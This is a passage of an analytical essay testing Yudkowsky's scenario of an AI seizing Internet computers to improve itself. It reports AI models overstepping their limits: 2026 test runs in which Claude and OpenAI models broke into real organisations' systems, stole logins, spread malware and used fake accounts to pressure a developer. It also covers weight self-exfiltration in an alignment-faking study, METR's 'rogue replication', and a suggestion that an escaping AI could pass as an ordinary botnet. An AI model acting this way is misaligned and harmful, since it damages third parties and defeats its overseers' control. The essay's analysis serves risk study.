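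Defenders might also notice the traffic. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour takes more than a quarter of a gigabit per second, far more than most home connections can send. The experts who spoke to Live Science thought that such transfers would stand out on a monitored company network, though a home network may have nobody monitoring it. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but reply that their agents moved the files in several different ways, sometimes by downloading the weights from a public website, and that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI. They also cite a 2024 finding by the security company Mandiant that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That would give a worm making one copy an hour plenty of time to spread.

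### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In 2026 several AI models broke into the systems of real organisations, which none of the replication studies had set out to test. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that the models were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking.

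Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six runs altogether. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

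In all four cases, the instructions described a simulation with no Internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One model stole login details, and another uploaded malicious software that 15 systems downloaded, according to Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet*. An older Claude model continued its attack after it began to suspect that the target was real.

The UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 Internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.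 This rate of nine in 43 can't be compared with the six in 141,006 from Anthropic's search, because most of the runs in that search probably had no working Internet connection.

These models were trying to finish an exercise, and the published accounts do not describe them gathering hardware or copying themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to the company's own security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it investigated. This is reassuring about the models' aims but less reassuring about Yudkowsky's scenario, because an AI with the narrow task of improving itself could treat other people's computers much as Mythos 5 treated the developer.

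There is some evidence that models will try to acquire resources. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents that said its makers would retrain it to obey harmful requests, copied out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. But Air and colleagues also note that the UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025.

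Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AISI disagree about whether they did so because they were better trained or because they recognised that they were in a test. If they did so because they recognised the test, tests like these will become less and less reliable as evidence of what a model would do outside them.

The incidents are a partial answer to O'Reilly's complaint about soft jelly, since nobody had planted flaws in these organisations' systems for the models to find. But they involved only a few systems at a time, and the models were among the most capable in the world and ran without their usual safeguards, so the incidents do not show that a middling AI could take over millions of computers.

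### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can also help defenders. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not work on the Guan study, told Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, that attack and defence are "mirrors of each other". He said that an AI that can find a weakness can also help to repair it. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch weaknesses before an attacker arrives.

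*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by the middle of November, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers have exploited only about 1.4 per cent of them, but that is much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

Repairs vary greatly depending on who is responsible for the software. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Progress looks much slower in Anthropic's public list of flaws that its models have found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that 217 were fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per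 cent of these were fixed, though some of the reports must have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

A patch also protects only the computers that receive it. Once a company publishes one, attackers can learn what the flaw was and target computers that have not installed the patch. Conficker spread this way in 2008, as did WannaCry in 2017, when it disabled hundreds of thousands of computers through a flaw Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. The worm that Guan and colleagues built could use a published description of a flaw without waiting for a person to write the attack. Finding and patching flaws faster may therefore make well-maintained computers safer but leave neglected ones more exposed.

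### Which computers an AI could capture

The case for Premise 2 is strongest for neglected household devices. Criminals already capture millions of them without AI, and many will never get another security update. An AI no cleverer than the one in the Guan study could probably capture them too if it had good tools, and it could change its methods when defenders blocked one way in. It would have to compete with botnet operators, some of whom lock other intruders out of the machines they capture.

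Servers with GPUs are harder to capture because they are scarcer and more valuable, and their owners have more reason to watch them. The models of 2026 can install themselves on such a server once they are inside, but nobody has shown a model finding and capturing large numbers of these servers on the open Internet. An AI would probably need to be closer to Mythos 5 than to the semi-sophisticated program Yudkowsky had in mind to do that.

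Taking "all the poorly defended computers on the Internet", as Yudkowsky puts it, is still too much to expect. Even the Conficker worm, which exploited a good security flaw and had almost no data to transfer, took about two months to reach 9 million machines. An AI could probably take many computers without being superhuman, as premise 2 requires, but on present evidence this would take days or weeks, and the computers easiest to capture would be the least able to run it.

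## How much computing power such an AI would need

An AI could use captured computers to keep one copy of itself running, to run many copies, or to train a better system. These uses require very different amounts of computing power, but Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" treats them as a single need. His AI already runs on a thousand processors, so it needs the extra machines to speed up its own redesign, not to keep running.

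Redesigning today's AI usually includes training it, which takes far more calculation than running the finished system. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 arithmetic operations to classify one picture. Training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, expected robots to be trained on large computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of anything that fits in a robot. The makers would then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

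### Estimates from the brain

Nobody had a general AI to measure, so the early estimates started from the human brain. Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in an image. The retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so a computer needs about a billion instructions a second to match it. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. In the 1970s he had estimated only 10^12 by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

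In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by counting signals. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to have a lot of redundancy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared four methods and found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to do what the brain does, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

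All these figures apply only if the AI has the right software, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. Instructions and arithmetic operations are different units, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Grace (2015) converts Moravec's figure to about 3 × 10^13 arithmetic operations a second.

Whether Yudkowsky's AI could match a brain's computing power by seizing a thousand PCs depends on which estimate is used. On Moravec's figures, a typical PC of 2008 would have had to be at least 10,000 times more powerful to match a brain, according to the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*. Such a PC could therefore run no more than about 10^10 instructions a second, and a thousand of them at most about 10^13. That total equals one brain at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a tenth of a brain by Moravec's estimate, and a ten-thousandth of a brain at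 the top of Carlsmith's range.

Yudkowsky suspected that such an AI might need less computing power than a human brain has. He wrote that a well-designed "midsize computer cluster" could probably do high-grade thinking much faster than a human. He thought a cluster could manage without most of the brain's parallel machinery because processors are so much faster than neurons. A reader of the post called this "patently false" and compared the brain to a GPU.

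Yudkowsky was probably about right on the size of the cluster, since a few servers can run a copy of a very large model in 2026. But the reader had a better idea of the hardware, because those servers rely on GPUs, which do huge numbers of calculations in parallel.

### Could a botnet host an AI?

Bostrom had already considered using other people's computers. A project of the late 1990s aimed to get 10^13 operations a second from 100,000 volunteers, who would install a screen saver that did calculations for a central computer. Bostrom thought brain simulations should be fairly easy to divide up, so with better connections, a huge simulation might one day run across the Internet.

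Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, added the possibility that an AI could steal computing power. He cited estimates that botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, ranged from a few thousand machines to 350,000. A top personal computer of the time could do 10^11 operations a second, so a botnet of 350,000 could in theory have reached 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second, or 35 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain. Real projects got much less out of each machine. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers for scientific calculations, had 290,000 active clients and a total speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, or a few billion per client.

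Sotala was more interested in the advantages such hardware would give an AI. The AI could think faster in a crisis, and its copies could exchange information constantly, more like the parts of one brain than like separate people, though he found it difficult to estimate how much bandwidth they would need. He calculated that an efficient AI might think 25 years' worth of thoughts in about eight seconds. But he assumed the brain performs 10^11 operations a second, citing Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), which estimates 10^14. With Moravec's figure, the same thinking would take a little over two hours, still an enormous advantage.

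People in online forums later argued about whether a botnet could do serious work. One sceptic doubted that anyone could use stolen machines to render the film *Avatar*, which took 35,000 processor cores and 104 terabytes of memory. Another participant replied that about 52,000 ordinary desktops could do it at half their capacity, and that criminals would rent out a botnet of that size for perhaps $2,500 a month. This is a good answer for films, because each frame is a separate job and the computers hardly need to communicate, but an AI is harder to divide up.

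In a similar exchange, a sceptic objected that a hundred random machines on a network don't provide a hundred times the useful computing power of one. Someone replied that an AI only needs enough machines to keep itself going. That may be enough for an AI that is trying to survive, but Yudkowsky's AI is trying to speed up, so the machines it seizes have to add useful computing power.

### Cannell on efficiency and retraining

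Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) makes the most detailed case against a sudden gain from captured hardware. Cannell, an engineer with a background in GPU programming, considers a very fast takeoff possible but unlikely.

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows at its temperature, which would leave plenty of room for a better design. Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison. He estimates that the brain's synapses perform perhaps 10^14 operations a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt per operation, which he says is too little for reliable conventional computing. Exotic computers might need less energy, but they would probably be much larger, slower or less reliable. He also argues that evolution and AI researchers have arrived at much the same methods,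 so nobody is likely to stumble on software that is thousands of times better.

Energy use would matter less to an AI that seizes computers than to an engineer, because the computers' owners would pay for the electricity. Even if the AI had to pay, energy would not be a serious obstacle. An AI that used 10,000 times as much power as the human brain would draw 100 kilowatts, which costs about $10 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

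Cannell's argument about training is more relevant to the scenario. He assumes that in each round of self-improvement, the AI must design and train a better learning system. In an earlier post, *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he compared a person's first 30 years to a training run of 10^23 to 10^25 operations. In the later post, he estimated that training a human-level AI on GPUs would take 10^24 to 10^26 operations, and assumed that each further level would take ten times as many as the last.

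Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could do about 10^26 operations a day. If reaching human level takes 10^26 operations, an AI that seized them all could not finish the next level within a week. If it takes 10^24, he thought the AI might climb three levels in a week, although by his own figures the third would take until nearly the end of the second week. He expected everything to take 10 to 100 times as long without very efficient methods for training on scattered machines.

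By January 2026 the stock of chips had grown to more than the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia GPU that can do about 10^15 operations a second, so a tenth of this stock could do 10^27 operations in about eight days. That would be enough for the step that Cannell thought all the GPUs of 2023 could not complete in a week. Cannell expected such growth to shift his estimates, but he argued that a world with more AI is also harder for any one AI to overtake.

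One reader asked Cannell why someone like Einstein is so much more productive than an average person without using more computing power, and why better software couldn't go further. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates the differences between top scientists, and that human ability seems to level off. Another reader objected that Cannell's argument proves too much, because it gives no reason why humans could pull so far ahead of other animals but AI could not pull as far ahead of humans.

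A different reader doubted that each improvement needs a large training run. In this reader's scenario, AI researchers mostly adjust and combine existing models, and rarely do full training runs. Cannell agreed with much of this, but thought large runs would remain important as long as models acquire most of their lasting knowledge that way. The reader's objection is strong because Cannell's limit on the pace applies only to full retraining. Another participant expected roughly a hundredfold improvement over six to twelve months before slow hardware changes became the obstacle.

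### Memory and the links between machines

The number of processors is a poor guide to whether an AI can run on them. Carlsmith points out that processors sit idle if a computer cannot store the information they need or deliver it fast enough. He mentions Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which had 10,000 terabytes of data on the connections between neurons. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

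Moravec and Bostrom expected memory to keep pace with speed, because computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation they could do in a second. AI chips have much less memory for their speed. A single H100 matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain in operations per second. At the old ratio it would have a million gigabytes of memory, but it has 80.

A language model runs well only if its weights fit in fast memory. Developers often shrink the weights to 4 bits (half a byte) each, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. The table shows how many devices with 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory it would take to hold two models of this kind.

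| Size of model | Memory for the weights | Devices needed if all 4 GB are free | Devices needed if 1 GB is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion parameters | 13 GB | 4 | 13 |
| 3 trillion parameters | 1,500 GB | 375 | 1,500 |

The last column is more realistic, because a device's own software uses memory and the model needs working space. Zhou and Freeman used 15 television boxes for a model of the smaller size.

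Splitting the model across home devices also limits how fast it runs. The model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through its layers in order. Suppose 13 household devices each hold one slice of the 26-billion-parameter model and pass their results along. The messages are tiny, but each might take 50 milliseconds to travel between two homes, which adds about 0.65 seconds per token. Each device also has to read its gigabyte of weights from memory. At 10 gigabytes a second, that takes a tenth of a second per device, or 1.3 seconds for all 13. The model needs about two seconds per token in total, whereas an H100 can read all 13 gigabytes in about four milliseconds.

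The larger model has fewer layers than there are devices, so each layer has to be split across several devices. If the model has 100 layers, each layer occupies 15 devices, which have to combine their results about twice before the next layer can start. Each token therefore requires about 200 exchanges, which take at least ten seconds. A thousand tokens of reasoning, roughly 750 words, would take nearly three hours.

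Household devices also go offline. If each has a 99 per cent chance of staying online for the next hour, there is an 88 per cent chance that all 13 will, but almost no chance that all 1,500 will. The AI would therefore need spare copies of every slice.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the time spent reading weights but not the storage needed. The devices can also work like an assembly line, each handling a different task, so their total output falls less than their speed on each task. This would suit an AI with thousands of separate ideas to check, but it would not help much with a long chain of reasoning in which every step depends on the one before.

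Better-equipped home computers avoid most of these problems. A single gaming PC with a 24-gigabyte graphics card can hold the smaller model, and models of about that size could install copies of themselves in Palisade's tests. The larger model needs data-centre hardware. Its weights would barely fit on a server with eight 192-gigabyte GPUs, though two servers would leave more working space.

### Where the computing power is

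Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The data miss some owners, and a chip's top speed is only a rough guide to how useful it is.

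The table compares this stock with what an AI might capture in people's homes. For a television box or router, the table uses 10^11 operations a second, which is Sotala's figure for a top PC in 2010. For a gaming PC, it uses a twentieth of the speed of an H100. The last column shows how long 10^25 operations would take if every machine worked perfectly. That number is the middle of Cannell's range for training a human-level AI.

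| Machines | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million television boxes and routers | 200 | 1.6 years |
| 1 million gaming PCs | 50,000 | 2.3 days |
| The world's AI chips in January 2026 | 15 million | 11 minutes |

A botnet of two million cheap devices, about the size of Kimwolf, has no more raw speed than 25 servers with eight H100s each. A million gaming PCs would be comparable to a large data centre, but still only about a third of 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

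*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large computing centres are easy to detect and that few organisations control them, which helps governments to regulate AI. This should also make large-scale theft easier to notice. However, the owners rent out much of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, and that a large part of Google's is unavailable to its AI lab, Google DeepMind. The leading labs together do not use most of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. This leaves many other customers, some of whom presumably protect their passwords poorly. An AI that stole a customer's login details could use chips in a well-defended data centre without defeating the centre's own security.

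### Training over distant machines

Developers have usually trained a large model in a single data centre because the chips have to communicate constantly. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that each chip processes some data, improves the weights slightly and shares the improvement with the others, several times a second. At two bytes per weight, one full update for the 26-billion-parameter model is 52 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take almost six hours to send it.

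Newer methods require much less communication. In DiLoCo (short for "Distributed Low-Communication"), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) presents a version from Google DeepMind for training across distant data centres, which needs less bandwidth and copes better with hardware failures. Both improvements would help an AI running on captured computers, which their owners can switch off at any moment.

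Memory remains a problem because each group usually holds the whole model, and training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight. Training the 26-billion-parameter model would need about 416 gigabytes, 32 times as much as running it at 4 bits. Each copy in training would therefore need 18 gaming PCs with 24-gigabyte cards, and those PCs would have to exchange data with each other far more often than the groups do.

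Large companies have a good reason to solve these problems, because it is hard to supply several gigawatts of electricity to one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes their efforts from those of volunteers who train a model together over the Internet without central control. An AI with a botnet would have to work more like the volunteers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that volunteer training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at the scale of the leading models. But Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that such projects will gather that much computing power this decade.

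Epoch AI's doubt applies less directly to an AI that steals computers, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to join, but it would have to stay hidden. At a tenth of perfect efficiency, a million gaming PCs would need about 23 days to perform 10^25 operations, with their graphics cards at full load the whole time. Many owners would notice the noise, the heat and the slow games. Running copies of the AI for a few hours a night would be much easier to hide than training a new one.

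### Renting computers and borrowing models

An AI could rent better hardware than most botnets would give it, and its earnings could pay for more. *Why AI may not foom*, an essay on LessWrong, assumes that an AI with four times the hardware would be four times as smart and might earn four times as much. It thus assumes much higher returns to hardware than Yudkowsky guessed. The essay still considers a soft takeoff a strong possibility, and argues that careful planning could keep an AI that is not yet superintelligent from getting more hardware.

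A modest income would keep many copies running. Cannell estimated in 2023 that renting all the world's flagship GPUs would cost over $1 million an hour, or roughly a dollar per GPU. At that price, $1 million a month would rent about 1,400 GPUs. They could run at least 1,400 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, or nearly 90 copies of the three-trillion-parameter one on 16 GPUs each. Training that takes 10^25 operations would occupy them for almost three months, even at perfect efficiency. Cannell also guessed that only about a tenth of GPUs are available to rent at any time. Chips are still scarce in 2026.

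METR analysed this route in 2024 under the name "rogue replication". In its scenario, AI agents escape human control, make money through scams or other work, and spend it on GPUs to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying to the point where they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people, and thought that hidden clusters of computers might let them survive attempts to shut them down. At the time, models were poor at many of the necessary steps. They have since become good at obtaining computing power from commercial suppliers, and the best can usually install a working model on a new server. It is less clear whether they could earn enough to keep growing while suppliers, banks and the police tried to stop them.

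Some agents need hardly any hardware of their own. OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in early 2026, runs agents that consist of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The files contain the agent's personality and instructions, while the model runs on a company's servers. To copy itself, such an agent only has to set up a cheap server, install OpenClaw and upload the files, which takes about a second. In Palisade's test, the largest Qwen model had to move weights more than two million times as large as these files.

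These agents are easy to copy, but the company that runs the model can refuse their requests, and the hosting company can close their servers. An agent might get around a ban by switching to another provider or to an open-weight model on rented GPUs. If it only called a model over the Internet, it could not change the model's weights, so it could improve only its own instructions and tools. An agent that spread to a million household devices would be very hard to remove, but almost all the computing power for its thinking would still have to be bought or stolen from the companies that run the models.

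## Whether one AI could pull ahead before anyone reacts

An AI that captures a million computers does not gain a commanding lead if other AIs of similar ability already run on more. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore depends on locality, the claim that a takeoff would happen inside one AI or project and not across the whole economy. He could more or less assume this in the story, because the AI on its thousand processors has no rivals there.

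In 2026 the AI would have several rivals. A million gaming PCs have about the same raw speed as 50,000 H100s, and Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. To get as much done as an AI running on all of Google's chips, the AI on the PCs would need algorithms a hundred times as efficient. The computing power needed to reach a given test score has been falling by a factor of about 3.2 a year, so a hundredfold advantage amounts to a lead of about four years. If Google gave its best AI only a tenth of its chips, a two-year lead would be enough. Both figures understate the lead needed, because the captured PCs would communicate far more slowly than chips in a data centre.

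Even if no single AI pulls ahead of the others, AIs as a group could still outpace humans, which would leave people no safer. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said this possibility is much harder to argue against than one AI pulling ahead of the rest.

### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

On 16 November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor in a new technology gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and it narrows when information leaks out, competitors share standards, or they need parts from one another. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors. Farming and industry spread far more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily, and he thought this was a good sign for the next big innovation.

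Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list, including one item that fits his scenario very well: whoever first grabs a resource gains a further advantage if the resource is worth much more than it takes to grab and defend. An AI can keep its rivals off a captured computer, unlike a good design, which many people can use.

Hanson also examined a real team that had tried to improve its own tools, led by the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because too little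 of what his team produced made the team itself more capable.

By December, Hanson was calling locality the "real sticking point". He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small features that developers can add one at a time). If AIs improve mostly by gathering content, and developers share standards, the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. A single project could get far ahead only if it found a long run of powerful architectural insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its power by about a million. He thought this was far too little, because taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

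Yudkowsky replied that this figure made sense only if it included growth after the AI had acquired nanotechnology, the ability to build machines molecule by molecule. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. A millionfold gain is six orders of magnitude, so by his estimate Hanson's twenty insights could be enough. The captured computers would contribute little to this total. Yudkowsky's guess about returns to hardware implies that 5,000 times the hardware would make the AI about eight times as fast, which is less than one order of magnitude.

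Hanson returned to the subject after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many well-made modules, so there is no single place to improve it. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and carrying it into the town square, but industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

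Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later version of the scenario that mentions theft directly. In it, a small team and its AI must become better than the rest of the world combined at some mixture of stealing resources and improving the AI, while everyone else, including other AIs, innovates and guards against theft. Hanson compared this to the plot of a supervillain comic and gave fifteen reasons to doubt it. Two are that architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research and that algorithms seem to improve mainly because hardware does. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites give weaker support than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

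Hanson's standard for theft is too strict a test of Yudkowsky's scenario. To capture neglected computers, an AI has to outwit only their owners, many of whom aren't defending them at all. Hanson's standard for innovation is harder to dismiss, because the AI must use a mediocre collection of machines to get ahead of rivals with much better ones.

Hanson still expected fast change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical essay, quotes a later forecast of his in which the world economy goes through a transition of roughly a decade and then doubles every few months or faster. He thought the doubling time had stayed fairly steady until now because single innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy.

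### Untested concepts

Hanson also objected to the concepts Yudkowsky used. Yudkowsky explained the history of life through "optimization", the ability to hit very small targets in a huge space of possibilities. He argued that the biggest changes come when something improves the process that does the optimizing. Hanson replied that nobody had tested this theory, and he tried it on cases he knew. The theory seemed to imply that writing caused the growth that came with farming, but few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little to help them farm. It also seemed to imply that scientific thinking caused industry, although scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier times and places without much effect.

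Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers was no better tested. It included labour getting cheaper over time but not minds that think faster than people. He asked which established theory could predict how quickly computer chips would have improved if, from 1970 on, the researchers had been running on the latest chips. Hanson pointed to his model as a crude first attempt.

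Yudkowsky was right that Hanson had no tested theory of such a world either, but that doesn't support Yudkowsky's own theory. His theory also needed stronger evidence than Hanson's, because he was using it to predict growth far outside anything on record.

### Bigger minds and shared designs

Yudkowsky thought Hanson pictured AIs as sealed boxes that behave like people and cost less. He argued that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years, though both add up to 10,000 years of work. A single bigger or faster mind might therefore outdo a community of ordinary ones.

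That argument works against an AI on captured computers. Its machines would be scattered and linked by slow connections, so it would be like a crowd of smaller minds competing with bigger ones in data centres.

His other argument for locality was that AIs would find it hard to share what they learn. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, they store the concept in different ways, even if they run the same code, and they need a common language before they can exchange what they know. Different designs make this harder still. Yudkowsky observed that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge for it, because it was easier to supply some examples and let the program learn. He expected improvements to an AI's code to stay with that AI for the same reason. AIs that understood AI theory could trade general insights, but he thought a takeoff would already have begun by the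 time there were many of them.

Hanson answered on 6 December that new technologies usually start with a confusing variety of designs and then settle on a few, as cars did after early experiments with steam. In his view, academic researchers built incompatible systems because they wanted to publish papers, while companies with customers had good reasons to follow standards. He said it was "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what people already know.

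Yudkowsky and Hanson each got something right about today's AI. Language models learn from raw text with little built-in knowledge, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But that text is a large part of the human heritage Hanson had in mind. Most leading models also have similar designs, and developers can train one model on the output of another. Moving a single skill from one model's weights to another's is still difficult, but copying a whole model is easy, even if a different company built it. In Palisade's tests, Claude models copied a Qwen model.

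Hanson has so far been closer to right than Yudkowsky about how much AI projects would share their advances. The best reason now to expect a new AI's gains not to spread is that the leading companies keep their weights and many of their methods secret. Such secrets tend to last only months or years, because staff change jobs and rivals can often work out roughly what was done.

### Christiano's slightly worse AI

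Paul Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument with his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He and Yudkowsky discussed it in a long written exchange in September 2021, which I will cite as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

The argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, since that is easier and almost as valuable. The slightly worse AI would already have transformed the world by the time the stronger one arrived, and many others would own something nearly as good. As Christiano told Yudkowsky, if one system could go "foom in a day", a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have taken off first.

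Christiano still expected the change to be fast. He imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months and again after three. If each doubling took half as long as the last, all the later ones would fit into the twelve months after the first. But he claimed that people would see the early doublings and that competitors would go through them at about the same time.

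Yudkowsky replied that steady progress in a technology need not produce steady effects. A nearly critical uranium pile existed before the first critical one, but only by about an hour. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of its ideas had handled 10 per cent as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

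Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, whereas AI developers try to make their systems as useful as they can. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, sales jump overnight, but a company that cared about profit would never have missed such an easy gain. Christiano gave a similar explanation for sudden advances such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that overtook earlier Go software. A large laboratory had moved into a field where individual programmers used to set the records. He expected far fewer jumps once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

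Spending on that scale makes it harder to find an easy gain that everybody else has missed, but an AI's success rate on a long task can still jump. If an AI has to complete five steps in a row to copy itself, raising its success rate on each step from 60 to 95 per cent raises its success rate on the whole task from about 8 to 77 per cent. This may partly explain why Claude models' success rate at installing a working model rose in nine months from 6 to 81 per cent.

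Events since 2021 have mostly matched Christiano's predictions. He expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would greatly speed up coding well before any takeoff. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Coding assistants did improve in steps, and by late 2026 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic without having taken off. This is only weak evidence about whether a sudden takeoff will follow, because Yudkowsky's view also allows years of steady improvement first. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

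### Whether the AI would hide

Yudkowsky doubted that people would get a useful warning, mainly because an AI might conceal what it can do. He argued that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect its operators to catch it, but that an AI certain of hiding everything would act. A small gain in ability could therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

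One of Yudkowsky's sketches from 2021 is close to his 2008 scenario. Developers, excited by an AI that improves other AIs, give it ten times as much GPU time. It becomes more general, realises that it should hide its abilities, and sets up a secret copy of itself elsewhere on the Internet. The copy steals GPUs and runs experiments until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility and that his view did not depend on it.

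An AI cannot stay hidden while it captures computers. In a laboratory it has to fool one group of operators, but on the Internet it has to avoid the attention of thousands of strangers. If each of 1,000 owners independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing something, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them did.

Passing as an ordinary botnet might serve the AI better than trying to avoid detection. Security companies find botnets all the time and usually assume that criminals run them. An owner who finds malicious software on a router has no particular reason to suspect a self-improving AI. The AI would still lose machines as people cleaned them, but people might not learn its real purpose until long after they first found the software.

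### Warnings from smaller break-ins

Christiano's argument implies that, in this scenario, AIs able to seize a small part of the Internet will come before one that can seize most of it. Defenders can then learn from the smaller attacks. In an early example, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure in 2026.

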